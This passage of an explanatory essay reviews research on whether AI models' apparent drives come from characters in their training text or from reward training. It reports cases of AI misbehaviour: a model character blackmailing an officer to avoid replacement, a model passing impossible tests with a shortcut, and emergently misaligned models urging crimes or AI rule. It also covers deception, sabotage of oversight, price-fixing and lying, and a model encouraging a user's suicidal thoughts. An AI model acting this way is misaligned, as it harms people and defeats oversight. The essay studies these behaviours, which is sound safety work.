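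The researchers tracked the "desperate" vector, a direction in the model's activity that they had derived from stories about desperate people. It was active while the model read emails in which the officer begged a colleague to keep quiet, so it reflected his desperation. It became active again while the model wrote Alex's reasoning, and spiked as Alex noted that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. Its activation returned to normal when Alex went back to ordinary emails. The model had used the same representation for the officer it was reading about and then for Alex, the character it was writing.

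Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross report that the rate rose to 72% with more "desperate" and less "calm" activity, and fell to 0% with steering in the opposite direction. The tests used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released, and the released model rarely behaves this way. The percentages show how much the representation can influence behaviour, but not how often users would encounter blackmail.

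Other vectors had effects that fit the emotions they are named after. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount, Alex told the whole company about the affair, losing his leverage over the officer. Reducing "nervous" activity also increased blackmail, as if Alex had stopped hesitating. Angry people sometimes waste their threats as Alex did, and this effect would be hard to explain if steering simply damaged the model or made nasty words more likely.

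The scenario is contrived. It gives a character a deadline, an enemy and the enemy's secret, which is more or less a blackmail plot, and the model may have been continuing the story in the obvious way. But the plot was the same with and without steering, so it can't explain the difference in blackmail rates.

It is less clear what the experiment shows about drives. Alex's drive in the story is to avoid being replaced, but the researchers steered his emotions rather than that drive. Desperation may only affect how far he will go to get something he already wants. The researchers could test this by keeping the affair in the emails, removing the planned replacement and steering with "desperate" again. If Alex still blackmailed the officer, the vector would be doing more than strengthening an existing motive.

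Goldenberg and Gross deny that Claude's representations shift its motivational state. They say a real shift changes the probability, speed and character of actions by more than a single cognitive representation would predict. The steering changed how often Alex turned to blackmail, and anger changed what he did with the secret. But the researchers produced these changes by steering single representations, so the experiment couldn't provide the evidence this standard requires.

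### Cheating in a calm voice

In a second set of tests, the model had to solve programming tasks whose requirements it couldn't meet honestly. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the tests used lists with a particular mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that relied on it. This second version passed the tests but would not work for lists in general.

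Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure and fell after the tests passed, although the model had not solved the problem. If the vector reflects a modelled need, passing the tests was enough to satisfy that need.

Steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it. When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced "calm" activity, the model's written reasoning was full of outbursts like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Increasing "desperate" activity led to just as much additional cheating, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation in the text. Similarly, Anna can't tell from the proud man's cheerful letter that he is looking for a way to borrow money, but she has no way to measure what is happening inside him. The researchers suggest monitoring these vectors while a model is in use, as an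 early warning.

These results would also fit Peiris's reading that the vector represents having few options left rather than desperation, because a programmer with few options left may cheat without feeling desperate.

### From insecure code to wanting to harm people

In these experiments, the researchers added the desperation themselves. Post-training can change a character's apparent motives more permanently, and sometimes by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

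Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would answer a request for help with sabotaged code. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose the model initially gives a 2% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 98% to its being a careful helper. A malicious character writes insecure code half the time, and a careful helper does so by mistake 1% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice is

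(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.505

After a second insecure answer, it is 0.98. A malicious character also wants other things, so the model's answers to unrelated questions change too.

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, both characters would be about equally likely to provide it, and the probability of malice would stay at 2%. Experiments support this prediction. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly, the model did not become broadly misaligned. The code implied different motives depending on the request. This is some of the best evidence that models learn about a character's motives during post-training, although a simpler association between unrequested harm and other harmful text might have the same effect.

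### A feature for villains

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change behind this behaviour. They found that training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced broad misalignment, so the training data didn't have to be code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

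The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to split the model's activity into 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had increased after the bad training, steered the original model with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. They called the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In text from the web, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

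The feature seems to have come from training on text about villains, and training on bad advice made it more active. It was noticeably more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad. The models still scored 0% for misalignment at that point, so their representation of the character had apparently begun to change before their answers did. The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then almost eliminated its misaligned answers by training it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code.

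But a model can adopt a villain's style without the ambition. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, and a model playing a sarcastic character who wants nothing in particular can still recommend robbing a bank. The main score also excluded answers that only expressed a wish for more power, so it doesn't measure ambition. Wang and colleagues did notice that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control than models trained on bad advice.

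*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer link to ambition in four open models. Most of the features that produced misalignment involved pursuing power and control and treating ethical limits as obstacles. One made a model imagine everyone in the world worshipping it. The prompts may have encouraged this, since the set both teams used includes a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Still, randomly chosen features almost never had such effects.

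To find out where these features come from, the researchers searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. This doesn't prove that the models learned the features from such pages, because the companies that trained the models haven't published their training data and the researchers had to search a substitute.

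The researchers then trained models on the human-written documents themselves, after tidying them up and adding a suitable user request to each. This didn't reliably produce misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When they trained on requests and answers that another model had written based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherence. Requests and answers based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model with the same training settings.

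Vetter and colleagues suggest that the training may attach an existing persona to the role of the Assistant rather than create a new one. On this account, a base model can already write an ambitious villain, and training then makes the villain answer the user's questions. However, the human-written documents may have failed only because web pages make poor answers to requests. The study doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of a language model's phrasing.

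### How firmly the Assistant stays in place

Runjin Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up as directions in their activity, which the researchers called persona vectors. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, instructions in the prompt and examples in the conversation can all shift a model along these directions. A single conversation can therefore change the Assistant's character through the same internal representation as further training, but the conversation's effect isn't permanent.

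Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much wider range of characters. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard, ghost and swarm, and recorded the average activity for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the Assistant. Evaluators and consultants resembled it most, and characters such as bards and ghosts least. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activity when answering as itself minus its average activity across the roles. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity completely.

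Post-training doesn't seem to create this axis. Lu and colleagues fed the same answers to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found that the roles differed in nearly the same main ways as in the post-trained version. Steering base models towards the Assistant end mainly made helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, more likely. The Assistant may therefore start out with a consultant's motives, perhaps including the wish to please clients, though the researchers didn't test for that wish.

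The models also moved along the axis during conversations. Programming and other practical tasks kept them near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about their nature pulled them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within a normal range along the axis reduced the problem. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant.

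This matters for the second and third steps of the route because, even if developers trained an Assistant with acceptable motives, the character whose words operate the tools may have changed after fifty messages. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found signs that a model's earlier training affects how it responds to bad training data. The model's activity on the test questions before the narrow training, and even its base version's activity, could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

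### Stories about good and bad AI

If the Assistant's motives come partly from stories, changing the stories should change the motives. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's training text. For two others, they left it in and added invented articles, stories and textbook chapters, which made up about 1% of the text. One model's additions showed AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

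The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one choice, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own values. The bad option always served some aim that an ambitious or frightened agent might have, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

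| Training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AI to the training text worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The improvement lasted through post-training. When the post-trained models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on these examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

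The bad stories had a weaker and less consistent effect. They made no difference in situations the invented documents didn't cover, and after post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues did find lasting increases in misalignment when they added such stories in other ways. Marks and colleagues cite this work as showing that stories push the finished assistant in both directions, but they don't mention these mixed results.

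These results support nostalgebraist's suggestion that writing about AI fills in parts of the Assistant that developers leave undefined. But they don't show that the model represents a motive. The invented documents explained the reasons for the AI's choices, yet a model could score well after learning only that AI assistants in such stories pick the obedient option. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than acting well over a long task. A better test of motive would put the same models in Alex's position, with the emails, the deadline and no list of options.

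### Persistence that no writer had

Reward training can produce behaviour that looks like a drive but isn't copied from anyone. The system attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score doesn't depend on whether the behaviour resembles anything a person would write.

Suppose each attempt to fix a faulty program has a 10% chance of success, independent of earlier attempts. A system that gives up after three attempts succeeds 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271), while one that keeps going for 30 attempts succeeds 96% of the time. If training rewards successful fixes and doesn't penalise wasted effort, it will favour whatever keeps the system trying. Few programmers have written down 30 attempts in a row, and most would have stopped sooner, so the system could become more persistent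 than the people whose text it learned from, and it wouldn't need to represent ambition or fear of failure to do so.

Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how much post-training can teach a model from scratch. One group found that language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. Another found that small pretrained models seemed to acquire new abilities when trained on difficult chess puzzles.

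Reward training can also select an existing character. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains no example of a villain's speech. Its private reasoning sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model already represented.

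A model rewarded for cheating on real programming problems scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight. Its "toxic persona" feature also became more active. The reward taught the model to cheat, and it may have become deceptive because it was also learning to act like the sort of character who cheats.

In other cases, the behaviour alone doesn't show where it came from. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profit of a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Ambitious businesspeople in books do both, but a system that had learned from reward to maximise a number might do them too.

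### How to tell the two sources apart

A system's aim can suggest whether it came from a character. Marks and colleagues expect that if post-training gives a system a simple aim that belongs to none of its characters, the aim will be predictable from what the developers rewarded, such as passing tests or keeping users engaged. An aim borrowed from a character may be one that nobody rewarded. A wish to make paperclips, for example, would suggest that the system borrowed it from stories about AI. Avoiding replacement is harder to classify, because a system could have picked it up from people who fear losing their jobs, or could do it because it can't finish a task after someone switches it off.

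To test whether reward training causes the blackmail, researchers could give the base model Alex's emails as a story and let it write what Alex does next. If it produced blackmail about as often as the post-trained model, there would be little reason to attribute the blackmail to reward training. If it almost never did, post-training must have contributed something, though that might be a change of character rather than a new drive.

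Researchers can also keep the task and change the character, for example by having a model write a story about a lazy programmer facing the same impossible tests. If the model's persistence comes from the character it is portraying, it should disappear, because lazy people give up. A habit learned from reward might remain, so that the lazy programmer implausibly makes 30 attempts. The coin-flip experiment, in which Claude predicted the result that led to the task it preferred, showed that post-training can affect text outside the Assistant's replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when it continues a bare list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user or Assistant present. But these effects may come from the Assistant's character influencing other text, so a persistent lazy programmer would not settle the question either.

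Looking inside the model could help show where a drive came from. Most features that researchers find in post-trained models already exist in the base versions. In one study, fewer than 1% were new, and new features often relate to behaviours such as refusing requests. If a system's persistence depended on one of the new features, that would be some evidence that it came from reward training. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret. Researchers could then overlook a drive that came from reward training because it doesn't resemble anything in human writing.

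The most direct experiment would be to remove a drive from the training text and see whether reward training brings it back. Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI by flagging about 9% of the text. Removing human ambition or the wish to stay alive would be far harder, because these motives appear in most stories and many ordinary letters.

### Why the harm doesn't depend on whose drive it is

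If Anna sends a cheque to a swindler who only pretended to be hungry, she still loses the money. Similarly, the officer who receives Alex's blackmail email faces the same danger whether the desperation belongs to a character, to the model or to nobody, because the danger depends on whether Alex can carry out the threat. A bare label marking Alex as "desperate" could be enough to produce one such email. For a long campaign, the system would also have to keep track of what Alex still wanted and notice when he had got it.

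The source of a drive matters for predicting and preventing harm. If Alex's desperation comes from the deadline in his emails, developers may be able to prevent it by changing the situation or training a calmer Assistant. They should also expect it in other conversations that put the Assistant under similar pressure. If the system instead learned to keep going because training rewarded it, a calmer character might only make its persistence harder to notice, and developers would have to change what they reward.

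A system could also learn its motive from stories and its persistence from reward. Most blackmailers in fiction give up or get caught after a few attempts. A system that had picked up Alex's fear of replacement and had learned from reward to try 30 times could be more dangerous than a system with only one of these traits.
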